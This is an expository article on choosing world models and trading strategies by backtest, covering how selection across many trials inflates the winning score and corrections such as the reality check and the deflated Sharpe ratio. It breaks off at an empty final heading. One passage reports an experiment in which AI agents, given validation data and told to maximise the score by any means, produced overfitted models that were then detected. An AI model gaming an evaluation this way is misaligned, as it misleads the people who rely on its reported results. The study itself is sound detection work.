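# Choosing World Models by Backtest Under Heavy Search

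## What it means to choose a world model by its record on the past

A world model is a predictor that, given what an agent knows and an action it could take, assigns probabilities to the possible outcomes. Examples include a central bank's model of how inflation responds to interest rates and a robot's learned simulator of its own arm. An agent can use a world model to compare actions before taking any. Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* traces the idea to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who suggested in 1943 that an organism with a small-scale model of reality in its head could use it to try out alternatives and choose the best.

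Researchers still disagree about what else the term should cover. Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *World Models*, a survey of the field, give a formal version that most of them could accept:

$$p(s_{t+1}, o_{t+1}, r_t \mid s_t, a_t)$$

Here $s_t$ is the state of the environment at time $t$, $a_t$ is the agent's action, $o_{t+1}$ is what the agent observes next, and $r_t$ is the reward it receives. The action is to the right of the bar, so the prediction is conditional on it. Unlike an ordinary forecast, a world model must therefore provide a prediction for each action the agent could take, including those it will never take.

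The agent, or whoever builds it, can choose a world model by backtesting many candidates, which means scoring them on past events whose outcomes are already known. Two hundred new events may take years to happen, but a computer can check a model against two hundred old ones in seconds, then do the same for a million other models. Being able to test so many models so quickly makes the method attractive, but it also causes most of the method's problems.

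### The procedure

1. A search produces candidates. A candidate is one world model, predictor or trading rule that the search puts forward for testing. The search may be a person with a spreadsheet, a program that varies a few settings, or a language model that writes new code.
2. A backtest scores each candidate. One scoring of one candidate is a trial.
3. The agent or its designer keeps the candidate with the best score.
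4. The agent takes the action that this model rates highest.

The last step is a small calculation. For each action $a$, the agent multiplies the probability of every outcome $x$ by the value $U(x)$ that it places on that outcome, adds up the products, and picks the action with the largest sum:

$$a^{*} = \arg\max_{a} \sum_{x} \hat{p}(x \mid a)\, U(x)$$

The winning model enters this formula only through its probabilities $\hat{p}$. The formula includes neither the number of trials nor the margin by which the winner won. An agent that follows the procedure exactly therefore acts the same way whether its model was the only one tried or the best of a million.

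Much depends on which data is used to score a candidate. Training data is what a candidate learns from. A holdout is data that the designers keep out of training and use only to score candidates. Fresh data consists of outcomes that occur after the designers have fixed the candidate. In *AIRA2*, which describes an AI research agent, Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) split the available labelled data at random, using 80% for training, 10% for scoring candidates during the search, and 10% for choosing the final winner afterwards. The agents that write the candidates never see the answers in either of the smaller portions. Both of these portions are holdouts, but neither is fresh data, because the answers existed before the search began.

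### What one honest test can establish

Suppose the backtest consists of 200 past yes-or-no questions, such as whether a bill passed, a delivery came on time or a customer renewed a contract. Half the answers are yes, and knowing one answer doesn't help predict the others. A candidate that flips a coin gets about 100 right.

A candidate's accuracy is the share of questions it gets right when any probability above 50% counts as a yes. The standard error, which is the typical distance between the measured accuracy and the candidate's true rate, is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, where $p$ is the true rate and $n$ is the number of questions. With 200 questions and a true rate near one half, the standard error is about 3.5 percentage points.

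If one candidate takes the test once and gets 120 of 200 questions right, its accuracy is 60%, with a range of two standard errors either side running from 53% to 67%. Flipping a coin for each answer would get 120 or more right only about three times in a thousand, so the result is strong evidence of some skill, though it gives only a rough estimate of how much. Ranking candidates is harder still, because the scores of two candidates that make unrelated errors must differ by about ten points before the gap reaches two standard errors. Halving the standard error would take 800 questions.

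All of this holds only if the designers fixed the candidate before scoring it, the answers could not have leaked into it, and nobody tried other candidates and dropped the ones that did worse.

Accuracy also leaves out confidence, which is a serious defect in a score for models that will guide decisions. The log score includes it by averaging, over all the questions, the logarithm of the probability that the candidate gave to the answer that came true. With logarithms to base 2, a candidate that always gives 50% scores −1 per question, and better scores lie closer to zero. The candidate that got 120 right has an accuracy of 60% however confident it was, but its log score depends on its confidence. If it attached a probability of 60% to each of its answers, its log score is −0.97, a little better than always giving 50%. If it attached 80%, the score is −1.12, so the agent would have done better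 by assuming 50% every time.

A common alternative is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, with yes as 1 and no as 0. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) uses it for language models. Both scores are proper, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting its actual probability estimate.

Traders use the Sharpe ratio, which is a strategy's average return above the risk-free rate divided by the standard deviation of that excess return. A strategy that beats the risk-free rate by 6% a year on average, with a standard deviation of 10%, has a Sharpe ratio of 0.6. Small samples are as much of a problem here as with the 200 questions. In *What survives honest evaluation?*, Gencay (2026) points out that the evidence for a strategy, measured in standard errors, grows as the Sharpe ratio times the square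 root of the number of years. A true ratio of 0.6 therefore needs roughly eleven years of data to be two standard errors above zero, and many backtests are shorter than that.

### Four things a high score can reflect

A high backtest score can reflect skill, luck in selection, leakage, or skill that does not extend to actions never tried. The score is a single number that may combine several of these.

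Skill means that the candidate has captured something about the world that remains true. In an example from Gencay, holding a fund that tracks large US companies had a Sharpe ratio of 0.42 from 2007 to 2016 and 0.85 from 2017 to 2025. Holding shares remained profitable, and finding this out required no search.

When a search keeps the best of many scores, it selects partly for luck. In another of Gencay's experiments, a language model wrote about a hundred trading strategies, and the best of 102 recorded trials had a Sharpe ratio of 1.69 on the years 2017 to 2021. Over the next four years, which the search had not used, its ratio was 0.18. The ratio for simply holding the same pool of shares also fell, from 1.15 to 0.60, so a harder market explains part of the drop, but not all of it. Luck can produce high scores on the 200 questions too. If a thousand people answered them by flipping coins,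 about three would get 120 or more right.

Leakage occurs when a candidate gets information about the tested events by a route that will not exist when it predicts the real future. Zhang and Stadie give the example of a language model asked whether some country will enter a recession by the last quarter of 2023. If the model's training text runs past that date, it may include news reports of the answer, and a correct forecast may only be memory. They distinguish leakage from recency, the legitimate advantage a model has on questions close to the end of its training text because it knows more about that period. Recency counts as skill, though the advantage fades as events move on.

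The fourth possibility can arise even when the test is sound. Suppose fifty of the 200 questions concern deliveries, all of which the company sent by road. A candidate may predict road deliveries very well, without luck or leakage, and still give worthless probabilities for rail. The backtest cannot reveal this because it has no rail deliveries to score. If the agent then compares road with rail, it relies on rail probabilities that nobody has checked. Quanta Magazine describes a related failure in an experiment by researchers at Harvard and MIT. A language model gave nearly perfect directions between any two points in Manhattan, but its performance collapsed when the researchers blocked 1% of the streets at random. The experiment changed the streets rather than the list of actions, but there too, good performance on ordinary trips did not show how the model would handle detours. *Towards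 Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a review of 163 works, argues more generally that predictive accuracy alone cannot show a world model to be safe, because errors can also enter through memory, planning or execution.

### Where people use the procedure, or propose to

Trading is the oldest and clearest case. A researcher, or now a language model, writes trading rules, a backtest scores them on past prices, and money is invested using the rule that scores best. Gencay argues that any agent that searches a space of solutions and reports its best result has the same problem.

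Language-model forecasters rely on backtests because testing them on open questions means waiting for the answers. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes the usual method, which is to restrict the system to what people knew at some past date and then ask it about questions that resolved afterwards. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) calls this retrospective forecasting. These systems are often world models only in a limited sense, since many of the questions involve no action by the forecaster.

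AI research agents run the search at scale. In *Discovering Crystal Structure Prediction Algorithms with an AI Co-Scientist* (2026), every candidate is a complete training program for a model that predicts crystal structures. The agent trains up to eight candidates at a time, scores each on validation data (a holdout), and gives more computing time to the lines of work that score well. Some agents use a simpler rule. Autoresearch, one of the systems that *FML-bench* (2026) compares, keeps a change only if it strictly improves the validation score.

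Model-based reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns a model of its environment and plans with it, comes closest to the full procedure. Zidan and colleagues cite the Dreamer systems, which learn behaviour entirely from futures simulated by their own learned models, and DeepMind's MuZero, which learns to predict only the quantities that matter for planning. The search usually adjusts one model in many small training steps instead of comparing finished models, but the agent still acts on a model selected for its fit to recorded experience.

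Two proposals in AI safety would depend far more on a world model than any of these systems do. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) want a verifier to prove that an AI's output meets a safety specification, using a world model that predicts what the output would cause. For a machine-learned world model, they suggest testing whether it gives enough credence to models that scientists have already built. They rate a full audit by human experts above that test, and formal verification against the laws of physics higher still. None of the checks they list scores the model on past events, though they expect predictive accuracy to be one of the main difficulties if language models write the world model. They also distrust testing as the only basis for safety, because every test assumes that its conditions resemble those of use.

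According to Dalrymple and colleagues, if a model is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ at each step, a policy proved safe over $n$ steps is safe in reality with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. A backtest gives only a weak estimate of $\varepsilon$. A model that answers all 200 questions in a backtest correctly could still, at 95% confidence, have an error rate of 1.5%. At that rate, the guaranteed probability of safety over 100 steps is about 22%.

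The other proposal, from Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, is "Scientist AI", a system that would explain and predict without pursuing goals. It would average the predictions of all theories, weighting each by how well it accounts for the data, multiplied by a prior that shrinks exponentially with the theory's description length (the number of bits it takes to state). They reject keeping only the best theory because they worry that an agent planning with a single overconfident model could find "false treasures" that exist in the model but not in reality.

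Nobody can compute that average exactly, so a neural network has to approximate it, and someone must choose which version of the network to use. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) allows designers to select among checkpoints, the versions saved during training, only by measures that come from the fixed dataset. They may not select by errors measured after deployment, because that would create pressure towards predictors that steer the world. Outcomes from that period can enter only the enlarged dataset of a later training run. As a result, fresh data, the cleanest check on a backtest, cannot be used to decide between checkpoints of the same run. The proposal also requires that the mechanisms behind future events match those behind past ones, and its theorems leave open whether the dataset contains enough information to recognise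 the hazards that matter.

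## Why the best of many backtests overstates accuracy

How much luck adds to a winning score is a matter of arithmetic, provided that the designers list every candidate before they see any result. (A search that learns from its scores as it goes needs separate treatment.) Write the score of candidate $i$ as

$$S_i = p_i + e_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the candidate's true accuracy, the share it would get right over an endless supply of new questions of the same kind. The noise $e_i$ comes from which 200 questions happened to be in the test. It averages zero for a candidate chosen in advance, but more than zero for the winner, because good luck helps a candidate win. The winner's average noise is the inflation in its score.

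If all $N$ candidates are equally good, the one with the largest error wins, as Arbuzov (2026) points out in *Decision System Engineering*, a model of how errors pass through hiring panels, peer review and leaderboards. The inflation then depends only on how large the largest of $N$ errors tends to be.

### The largest of many noise draws

Suppose $N$ candidates all flip coins. Their noise is close to normal, with a standard deviation $\sigma$ of about 3.5 percentage points. Far above zero, the chance that one draw exceeds a level $x$ falls roughly as $\exp(-x^2/2\sigma^2)$. The largest of $N$ draws should land near the level that each draw exceeds with probability $1/N$, since about one of them will get that far. Setting the two equal and solving for $x$ gives

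$$x \approx \sigma\sqrt{2\ln N}$$

A short proof shows that the expected maximum never exceeds this value. For any positive number $t$,

$$\exp\left(t\,\mathbb{E}[\max_i e_i]\right) \le \mathbb{E}\left[\exp(t \max_i e_i)\right] \le \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{E}\left[\exp(t e_i)\right] = N\exp(t^2\sigma^2/2)$$

The first step is Jensen's inequality, and the second holds because the largest of several positive numbers is at most their sum. Taking logarithms and dividing by $t$ gives $\mathbb{E}[\max_i e_i] \le \ln N/t + t\sigma^2/2$. The right-hand side is smallest at $t = \sqrt{2\ln N}/\sigma$, where it equals $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln N}$. The proof does not require the candidates' errors to be independent, so it also covers candidates that resemble one another.

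At realistic values of $N$ the square-root formula is somewhat too high. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, give a closer approximation for the expected maximum $m_N$ of $N$ independent standard normal draws:

$$m_N \approx (1-\gamma)\,a + \gamma\,b$$

A single draw exceeds $a$ with probability $1/N$ and $b$ with probability $1/(2.718N)$, and $\gamma$ is about 0.577. The formula comes from extreme value theory. Subtracting $a$ from the maximum and dividing by $b-a$ gives a quantity whose distribution approaches the Gumbel distribution, which has mean $\gamma$. For 1,000 draws, $a$ is 3.09 and $b$ is 3.38, so the formula gives 3.26, compared with an exact value of 3.24.

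| Coin-flipping candidates | Expected maximum, in standard deviations | $\sqrt{2\ln N}$ | Expected best score on 200 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.15 | 55% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.03 | 59% |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 3.72 | 61% |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 5.26 | 67% |

Luck adds 11 points to the best score over the first thousand candidates and about 6 more over the next 999,000. Most of the inflation is therefore already present in small searches, and it grows slowly after that. Bailey and colleagues show the same effect in Sharpe ratios. Over one year of data, the measured ratio of a strategy with no skill has a standard error of about 1, so a researcher who tries ten such strategies should expect the best to show a ratio of about 1.57. The deflated Sharpe ratio, a later correction, uses the same formula to calculate the score that luck alone would produce.

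The overstatement shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of questions. With 800 questions instead of 200, the best of 1,000 coin-flippers would score about 56%. *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (de la Pena, Lin and de la Peña, 2026) shows how the excess builds up when all models answer the same questions. The first quarter of the questions produces half of the leader's expected surplus of right answers. After 50 questions, the leader among 1,000 coin-flippers is about 11 answers ahead of the expected 25. After 200 questions, the leader, probably a different one by then, is about 23 ahead of the expected 100.

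### Search finds a better model and overstates it

Real candidates differ in skill. Suppose their true accuracies follow a normal distribution around 50%, with a standard deviation $\tau$ of 2 points. The scores now vary with both skill and chance, which are independent, so the variances add, and the standard deviation of the scores is $\sqrt{2^2 + 3.54^2} = 4.06$ points. The best of 1,000 should score $50 + 3.24 \times 4.06$, or about 63%.

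To see how much of that is real, consider the best prediction of a candidate's true accuracy from its score, where $\mu$ is the average accuracy of all candidates:

$$\mathbb{E}[p_i \mid S_i] = \mu + \lambda(S_i - \mu), \qquad \lambda = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2} = \frac{4}{16.5} = 0.24$$

Statisticians call this shrinkage because it pulls each score towards the average. The factor $\lambda$ is the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences. The formula still holds for the winner because it already conditions on the winner's score. Once $\mu$ and $\tau$ are known, the other candidates' scores add no information about the winner's accuracy.

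The winner scores 13.2 points above average. About 3.2 points of that lead, a fraction of 0.24, are real, so its true accuracy should be about 53%. The other 10 points are overstatement. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) derives the same split for language models that rewrite their own instructions. Arbuzov's formula for the overstatement, $\sigma\sqrt{1-\lambda}\,m_N$, also gives 10 points here.

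The search was worth running because it found a model about 3 points better than a random pick, although the model's score implied a gain of 13. *Valuing Winners* (2026), on randomized experiments, separates this kind of overestimate from regret, the loss from not selecting the best option. Regret depends only on which option is selected, not on its estimated value. The best of the thousand candidates should have a true accuracy of about 56.5%, so the regret here is 3.3 points, a third of the overestimate. An agent that only needs to choose a model suffers only the regret. If it also relies on the model's measured accuracy when it picks an action, the overestimate can distort that choice too, which is how the optimizer's curse arises.

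With a million candidates instead of a thousand, the expected best score rises from 63% to 70%, while the winner's expected true accuracy rises from 53% to 55%. Under these assumptions, each extra point of score corresponds to only about a quarter of a point of true accuracy.

Hu and Tang tested the shrinkage model on real candidates. Qwen language models proposed four rewrites of an instruction at a time, and Hu and Tang scored each rewrite on 600 held-out items. They repeatedly split these items in two, picked the best rewrite of each batch on one part, and measured its lead over the batch average on both parts. Across nine settings, with 8 to 256 items used for selection, the model predicted the share of the lead that remained on the other part with an average error of 0.064. With 16 items, only 1% to 51% of the winner's measured lead was real. The error fell to 0.034 when they replaced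 the model's normal distribution of true effects with the observed one. A few catastrophic rewrites had widened the spread of true effects, so the normal version overestimated how much of the lead would remain.

The normal assumption can also make the shrinkage formula underestimate a candidate's accuracy. Suppose 999 candidates flip coins and one has a true accuracy of 70%. The standard deviation of true accuracies is then only 0.6 points, so $\lambda$ is 0.03, and the formula gives a candidate that scores 70% an estimated true accuracy of 51%. But a coin-flipper almost never gets 140 of 200 questions right, so the candidate that did is almost certainly the good one. It therefore matters a great deal whether a search is likely to turn up a rare and much better model, and the average spread of past candidates may not reveal this.

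### Bounds that need no assumption about the candidates

A more cautious approach assumes nothing about how skill varies. Hoeffding's inequality says that the score of one fixed candidate on $n$ questions misses its true accuracy by $d$ or more with probability at most $2\exp(-2nd^2)$. With $N$ candidates, the chance that at least one misses by that much is at most $N$ times as large, a step known as the union bound. Setting the total to $\delta$ and solving for $d$ gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$ and for all the candidates at once,

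$$|S_i - p_i| \le \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2N/\delta)}{2n}}$$

The union bound covers every candidate, so it covers the winner. With 200 questions and 95% confidence, the margin is 16 points for 1,000 candidates and 21 points for a million. At 1,000 candidates, the winner that scored 63% could have a true accuracy as low as 47%. The shrinkage estimate of 53% is more useful, but only because it is based on knowledge of the candidates that the union bound does not require.

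The same inequality can be written in terms of a candidate's description length in bits. Identifying one entry in a list of 1,000 takes about 10 bits, and in a list of a million about 20. If $L$ is the number of bits, $L\ln 2$ can replace $\ln N$ in the bound. A designer can give shorter codes to the candidates they find more plausible, as long as they fix the codes before scoring any candidate. A candidate with a 3-bit code would have a margin of 12 points instead of 16.

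Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, tested whether good models have short descriptions. An AI agent searched for models using validation scores, a second condensed the winning strategy into a prompt of at most 32 or 64 tokens, and a third rebuilt the model from that prompt and the training data alone. Across eight tasks, models rebuilt from 32-token prompts largely matched the originals' performance. The researchers then gave agents access to the validation data and told them to maximise the validation score by any means. Models rebuilt from short prompts did not reproduce the resulting gains. Using failure to reproduce as a test for overfitting, the researchers caught every overfitted model and wrongly flagged 9% of the honestly built ones.

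The guarantee is much weaker than this result. If the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, a 32-token prompt can carry about 530 bits. The margin would then exceed 95 points on 200 questions, which makes it useless, and would still be about 6 points on 50,000 validation examples. The experiment supports the idea that successful strategies are simple, mostly through the reproductions rather than the bound.

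A third bound measures how strongly the choice of winner depends on luck. Russo and Zou (2015), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, prove that

$$\left|\mathbb{E}[S_T - p_T]\right| \le \sigma\sqrt{2\,I(T;S)}$$

where $T$ is the candidate that the rule selects and $I(T;S)$ is the mutual information between that choice and the scores. Mutual information measures how much knowing the scores reduces uncertainty about the choice. If the designers choose the candidate that runs fastest, and speed has nothing to do with luck on the test, the information is zero and so is the inflation. If they choose the best of $N$ equally good, independent candidates, the information is $\ln N$, and the bound becomes the familiar $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln N}$. Picking at random from the top ten of 1,000 lowers the information to $\ln 100$, so the bound is the same as for the best of 100.

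These results agree because they all have the form $\sigma\sqrt{2 \times \text{information}}$. For accuracy on $n$ questions, $\sigma$ is at most $1/(2\sqrt{n})$, and at that value Hoeffding's margin equals $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln(2N/\delta)}$. In the union bound, the information is the logarithm of the number of candidates plus a term for the confidence level. In the description-length bound, it is the length of the candidate's description in bits, and in the mutual-information bound, it is only the information that the selection takes from the scores. For 1,000 equally accurate candidates, the limit on average inflation is 13 points and the true figure is 11.

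The mutual-information bound and the union bound differ when the candidates are unequal. Russo and Zou simulated 1,000 estimates, all with a true value of zero except one, which they set between one and four standard errors above the rest. On the 200 questions, this is equivalent to one candidate with a true accuracy between 53.5% and 64% among 999 with a true accuracy of 50%. As the good candidate improved, it won more often, the choice became more predictable, and both the mutual information and the inflation fell. The union bound stayed the same because it depends only on the number of candidates.

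The mutual-information bound can also overstate the inflation. If a designer uses the first candidate's score as a random number to pick one of the others, the choice depends completely on the scores, yet the inflation is zero if the candidates' errors are independent. The bound also applies to the average over many repetitions, while the union bound gives a margin for a single test. *Max-Information, Differential Privacy, and Post-Selection Hypothesis Testing* (2016) helps connect the two by showing how a limit on mutual information leads to valid significance tests after selection.

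### Near-duplicates and the effective number of trials

The effective number of trials in a search is the number of independent trials that would inflate the best backtest score by the same amount. For a search over one model and 999 trivial variants of it, this number is below 1,000 because the variants are not independent.

Suppose 1,000 candidates answer by coin flip, and the errors of every pair have correlation $\rho$. The noise they share raises or lowers all the scores together and averages zero, so it affects neither which candidate wins nor the winner's expected score. Only the remaining noise, with standard deviation $\sigma\sqrt{1-\rho}$, contributes to the expected inflation. If any two candidates give the same answer to 75% of the questions, $\rho$ is 0.5, the best should score about 58%, and the effective number of trials is about 56. If they agree on 95%, $\rho$ is 0.9, the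 best should score under 54%, and the effective number is about 4. The shared noise still affects any single test, so even if a search has an effective number of 1, its winner's score is as uncertain as that of one candidate tested without a search.

A common shortcut, the Kish effective size, estimates the number from the average correlation $\bar\rho$ as

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(N-1)\bar\rho}$$

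This formula gives the number of independent draws whose mean would be as precise as the mean of the correlated draws. Arbuzov uses it this way for committees, where twelve members whose biases have a correlation of 0.9 remove bias about as well as 1.1 independent members. The formula can be far off for the maximum. With 1,000 candidates and a correlation of 0.5 between all pairs, it gives 2, but the best score is inflated as much as the best of 56 independent trials.

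The effective number of candidates depends on the pattern of similarity among them as well as the average. If 100 candidates consist of four identical copies of each of 25 different models, the average correlation is 0.03 and the effective number is 25. If instead every pair has a correlation of 0.03, the effective number is about 90. The Kish formula gives 25 in both cases.

Searches by language models produce many near-copies. In *Can a search hold its own bar?* (Gençay, 2026), a follow-up to the trading experiments described earlier, roughly 40% to 70% of the candidates in a typical run of a hundred had returns that correlated at 0.95 or higher with those of an earlier candidate. The Kish size of these runs was between 10 and 32. Another measure, based on how many independent directions the returns vary in, gave only 6 to 8. Bailey and colleagues suggest a similar reduction by principal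 component analysis, which replaces many correlated series with a few uncorrelated ones. Because the results differ so much by method, reports should state which method produced an effective number. *MadEvolve* (2026) describes an evolutionary search for trading systems. The trials in such a search are also not independent, because each new candidate builds on the history of earlier ones.

### Noisier candidates and heavier tails

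Some candidates' scores may be noisier than others'. Suppose 500 coin-flippers answer all 200 questions and another 500 abstain on all but 50. The second group's scores have a standard deviation of 7 points. Its best member should score about 71%, against 61% for the best of the first group, so the overall winner will nearly always be a candidate that answered only 50 questions. Arbuzov lists this among known patterns in rankings, where small units fill both the top and the bottom.

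With the average noise of 5.3 points, the expected-maximum formula would predict a best score of 67%, which is too low. Russo and Zou's version for unequal noise uses the typical noise of the selected candidates, which is close to 7 points here. Shrinkage also handles unequal noise if each candidate gets its own $\lambda$. If true accuracies vary by 2 points, a candidate with 122 of 200 right (61%) is a better choice than one with 36 of 50 right (72%), because its expected accuracy is 52.7% rather than 51.6%.

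Inflation grows faster with the size of the search when errors have heavy tails. This can happen with trading returns, because one extraordinary day can dominate a backtest, but not with accuracy scores, because no single question can change the score by more than $1/n$. If errors follow an exponential distribution, whose upper tail is heavier than the normal one, the expected maximum of 1,000 draws lies 6.5 standard deviations above the mean instead of 3.2. For a million draws it is 13.4 instead of 4.9. Inflation then grows in proportion to $\ln N$ instead of $\sqrt{\ln N}$, so each doubling of the search adds about the same amount. Russo and Zou prove an upper bound of this kind for errors with roughly exponential tails. For exponential errors and a rule that picks at random among scores above a high threshold, they also prove that the inflation is at least half the entropy of the choice,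 so the faster growth does occur. With still heavier tails, such as those that follow a power law, inflation grows as a power of $N$, and a correction that assumes normal errors would miss most of it.

### Inflation without overfitting

Overfitting usually means that a single model's parameters have fit chance patterns in the data. *In-Sample and Out-of-Sample Sharpe Ratios for Linear Predictive Models* (2025) studies this case for trading models. If the true Sharpe ratio stays fixed, adding signals to a model widens the gap between its Sharpe ratio on the data used to fit it and its ratio on new data, even when no other models are compared.

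Selection can inflate the best score even when no parameters are fitted. The thousand coin-flippers learned nothing from the 200 questions, and the best of them still scored 61%. Bailey and colleagues give the example of a simple trading rule with seven on-off switches, which allow 128 possible settings. If the settings have no skill and produce independent results, the best should show a Sharpe ratio of about 2.6 on one year of data.

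The two problems are closely related mathematically, since fitting parameters is itself a search through many possible models. Russo and Zou use this to bound overfitting in classifiers. For a linear classifier with ten parameters fitted to 200 yes-or-no answers, their upper limit on the information is about 40 in natural-log units, the same as for a choice among $2 \times 10^{17}$ separate candidates. The corresponding limit on inflation is 32 points, though the actual inflation may be much lower.

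Scoring a fitted model on a holdout removes the advantage it gained from its training data, but scoring a thousand fitted models on the same holdout and keeping the best inflates the best score again. Complexity penalties do not solve this, because they apply to one model at a time. Bailey and colleagues describe a researcher who uses such a penalty as a test with a 5% chance of passing a worthless model, so after 20 attempts, one worthless model should pass.

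## Correcting the score for the number of trials

A researcher can correct for a search by holding its winner to a standard that rises with the number of trials. Finance has the most developed methods for this, because traders have more strategies to test than years of prices to test them on. The methods require different records of the search and can give conflicting results for the same winner.

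### The reality check

White (2000), in *A Reality Check for Data Snooping*, tests the hypothesis that the best candidate in a search is no better than a benchmark, such as flipping a coin or holding an index fund. "Data snooping" means using the same data more than once to choose or test models. On the 200 questions, with coin-flipping as the benchmark, the test works as follows:

1. Compute each candidate's lead over the benchmark, averaged over all questions. Call it $\bar f_k$ for candidate $k$.
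2. Draw 200 questions at random from the original 200, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all. Recompute every candidate's average lead on this resample, $\bar f_k^{*}$.
3. Take the difference $\bar f_k^{*} - \bar f_k$ for each candidate. It reflects only the luck of the draw, because the subtraction removes the candidate's measured lead. Record the largest difference among all the candidates.
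4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several thousand times. The p-value is the share of these maxima that equal or exceed the winner's actual lead.

If 1,000 independent coin-flippers take the test, the winner needs about 128 right answers to pass at the 5% level. A single candidate tested without a search would need 113.

Every candidate is scored on the same resampled questions, so the maxima reflect any similarity between candidates. If each pair of candidates agrees on 95% of the answers, the required score falls to about 119, with no need to estimate an effective number of trials. When neighbouring observations depend on one another, as in price data, White resamples blocks of consecutive observations instead of single ones.

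The test treats every candidate as if it exactly matched the benchmark, even one that did far worse. Including very poor candidates in the search therefore adds noise to the maxima, which can raise the required score but never lower it.

### A higher hurdle and a longer record

A simpler correction is to raise the threshold for every new finding. Harvey, Liu and Zhu (2014), in *… and the Cross-Section of Expected Returns*, catalogued 316 factors from 313 papers. A factor is a variable that supposedly explains why some shares earn more than others. Researchers usually accepted a factor if its t-ratio, the estimated effect divided by its standard error, exceeded 2.0. Harvey and colleagues argue that a new factor's t-ratio should exceed 3.0, and that most claimed findings in the field are probably false. They would set a lower threshold, though still above 2.0, for a factor that comes from theory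 than for one that comes from a purely empirical search.

*Backtesting* applies the same reasoning to trading strategies by converting Sharpe ratios into t-ratios. A strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 0.6 needs about 11 years of data to reach a t-ratio of 2.0 and about 25 years to reach 3.0.

A fixed hurdle is easy to apply but doesn't adjust to the size of a particular search. A hurdle of three standard errors on the 200 questions requires 122 right answers, and the chance that at least one of 1,000 independent coin-flippers gets that many is about two in three. The Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests, would require a t-ratio of about 3.8 for 316 tests. Harvey and colleagues consider this correction too strict. They also discuss methods that limit the proportion of false findings among the accepted ones, instead of the chance of making even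 one. White controls the chance of even one false finding because the user will act on the single best model, as will an agent choosing a world model.

The researcher can instead collect a longer record. Bailey and colleagues turn the expected-maximum formula around to find the minimum backtest length. This is the number of years $y$ at which the best of $N$ independent strategies without skill should show an annual Sharpe ratio of only $S$:

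$$y \approx \left(\frac{m_N}{S}\right)^2 < \frac{2\ln N}{S^2}$$

With $S = 1$, two years of data allow only 7 trials and five years allow 45. A search of 1,000 trials needs about 11 years of data, and a search of a million needs about 24. By the same calculation, a test made up of yes-or-no questions needs about 1,050 of them to keep the expected best score of 1,000 coin-flippers to 55%.

Bailey and colleagues call this length necessary but not sufficient. It only keeps the average of the luckiest score at $S$, so the luckiest score will still exceed $S$ in nearly half of all searches. The formula helps most before a search, when the researcher can still limit the number of candidates to what the data will support.

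### The deflated Sharpe ratio

Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, correct a winning strategy's score for both the number of trials and returns that do not follow a normal distribution. The calculation begins with the ratio that luck should produce:

$$SR_0 = \sqrt{V}\,m_N$$

Here $V$ is the variance of the Sharpe ratios across all trials, and $m_N$ is the expected maximum of $N$ standard normal draws. The deflated Sharpe ratio then measures how far the winner's ratio $\widehat{SR}$ lies above that threshold:

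$$\text{DSR} = \Phi\left(\frac{(\widehat{SR}-SR_0)\sqrt{T-1}}{\sqrt{1-s\,\widehat{SR}+\frac{\kappa-1}{4}\widehat{SR}^2}}\right)$$

Here $T$ is the number of returns, $s$ is their skewness and $\kappa$ is their kurtosis (3 for a normal distribution). Both Sharpe ratios are per period (daily for daily returns). $\Phi$ converts a number of standard errors into a probability. Occasional large losses or many extreme days make a strategy's measured Sharpe ratio less reliable, so they increase the denominator.

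Gencay's language-model search had 102 trials, for which $m_N$ is about 2.54. The luck threshold was an annual Sharpe ratio of 1.21, which implies that the trials' ratios had a standard deviation of about 0.48. The winner's ratio was 1.69. Over five years, an annual Sharpe ratio has a standard error of about 0.45, so the winner was 1.07 standard errors above the threshold and its deflated Sharpe ratio was 0.86. At the same threshold, the winner would have needed an annual ratio of about 1.95 to raise its deflated ratio to the customary 0.95.

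A deflated figure of 0.86 means that a strategy with a true ratio of exactly 1.21 would have had a measured ratio below 1.69 in 86% of cases. It does not mean that the strategy being tested has an 86% chance of being skilful.

Replacing the Sharpe ratio with accuracy adapts the method to the 200 questions. The table shows how many right answers the best of 1,000 coin-flippers needs under each rule.

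| Rule | Independent candidates | Candidates that agree on 95% of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Three standard errors above 50% | 122 | 122 |
| Reality check at the 5% level | 128 | 119 |
| Deflated score of 0.95 | 135 | 119 |

For independent candidates, deflation is much stricter than the reality check. The threshold of 123 already includes the winner's expected luck, and the formula adds a full margin for the noise in one candidate's score. A thousand independent coin-flippers would produce a winner with a deflated score above 0.95 in fewer than one search in a thousand, although a cutoff of 0.95 suggests a 5% error rate. The margin is justified for near-duplicates because the noise they share does not widen the spread of their scores.

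A more serious problem is that $V$ includes real differences in skill. Suppose the true accuracies of 1,000 candidates vary around 50% with a standard deviation of 10 points. The best should score about 84%, and by the shrinkage formula its true accuracy should be about 81%. But the wide spread also raises the luck threshold to 84%, so the deflated score would be about 0.5 and the researcher would reject an excellent model. It would easily pass the reality check, because that test estimates noise by resampling each candidate's own answers. Deflation works best where most of the spread in scores is noise, as it often is in trading.

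### The probability of backtest overfitting

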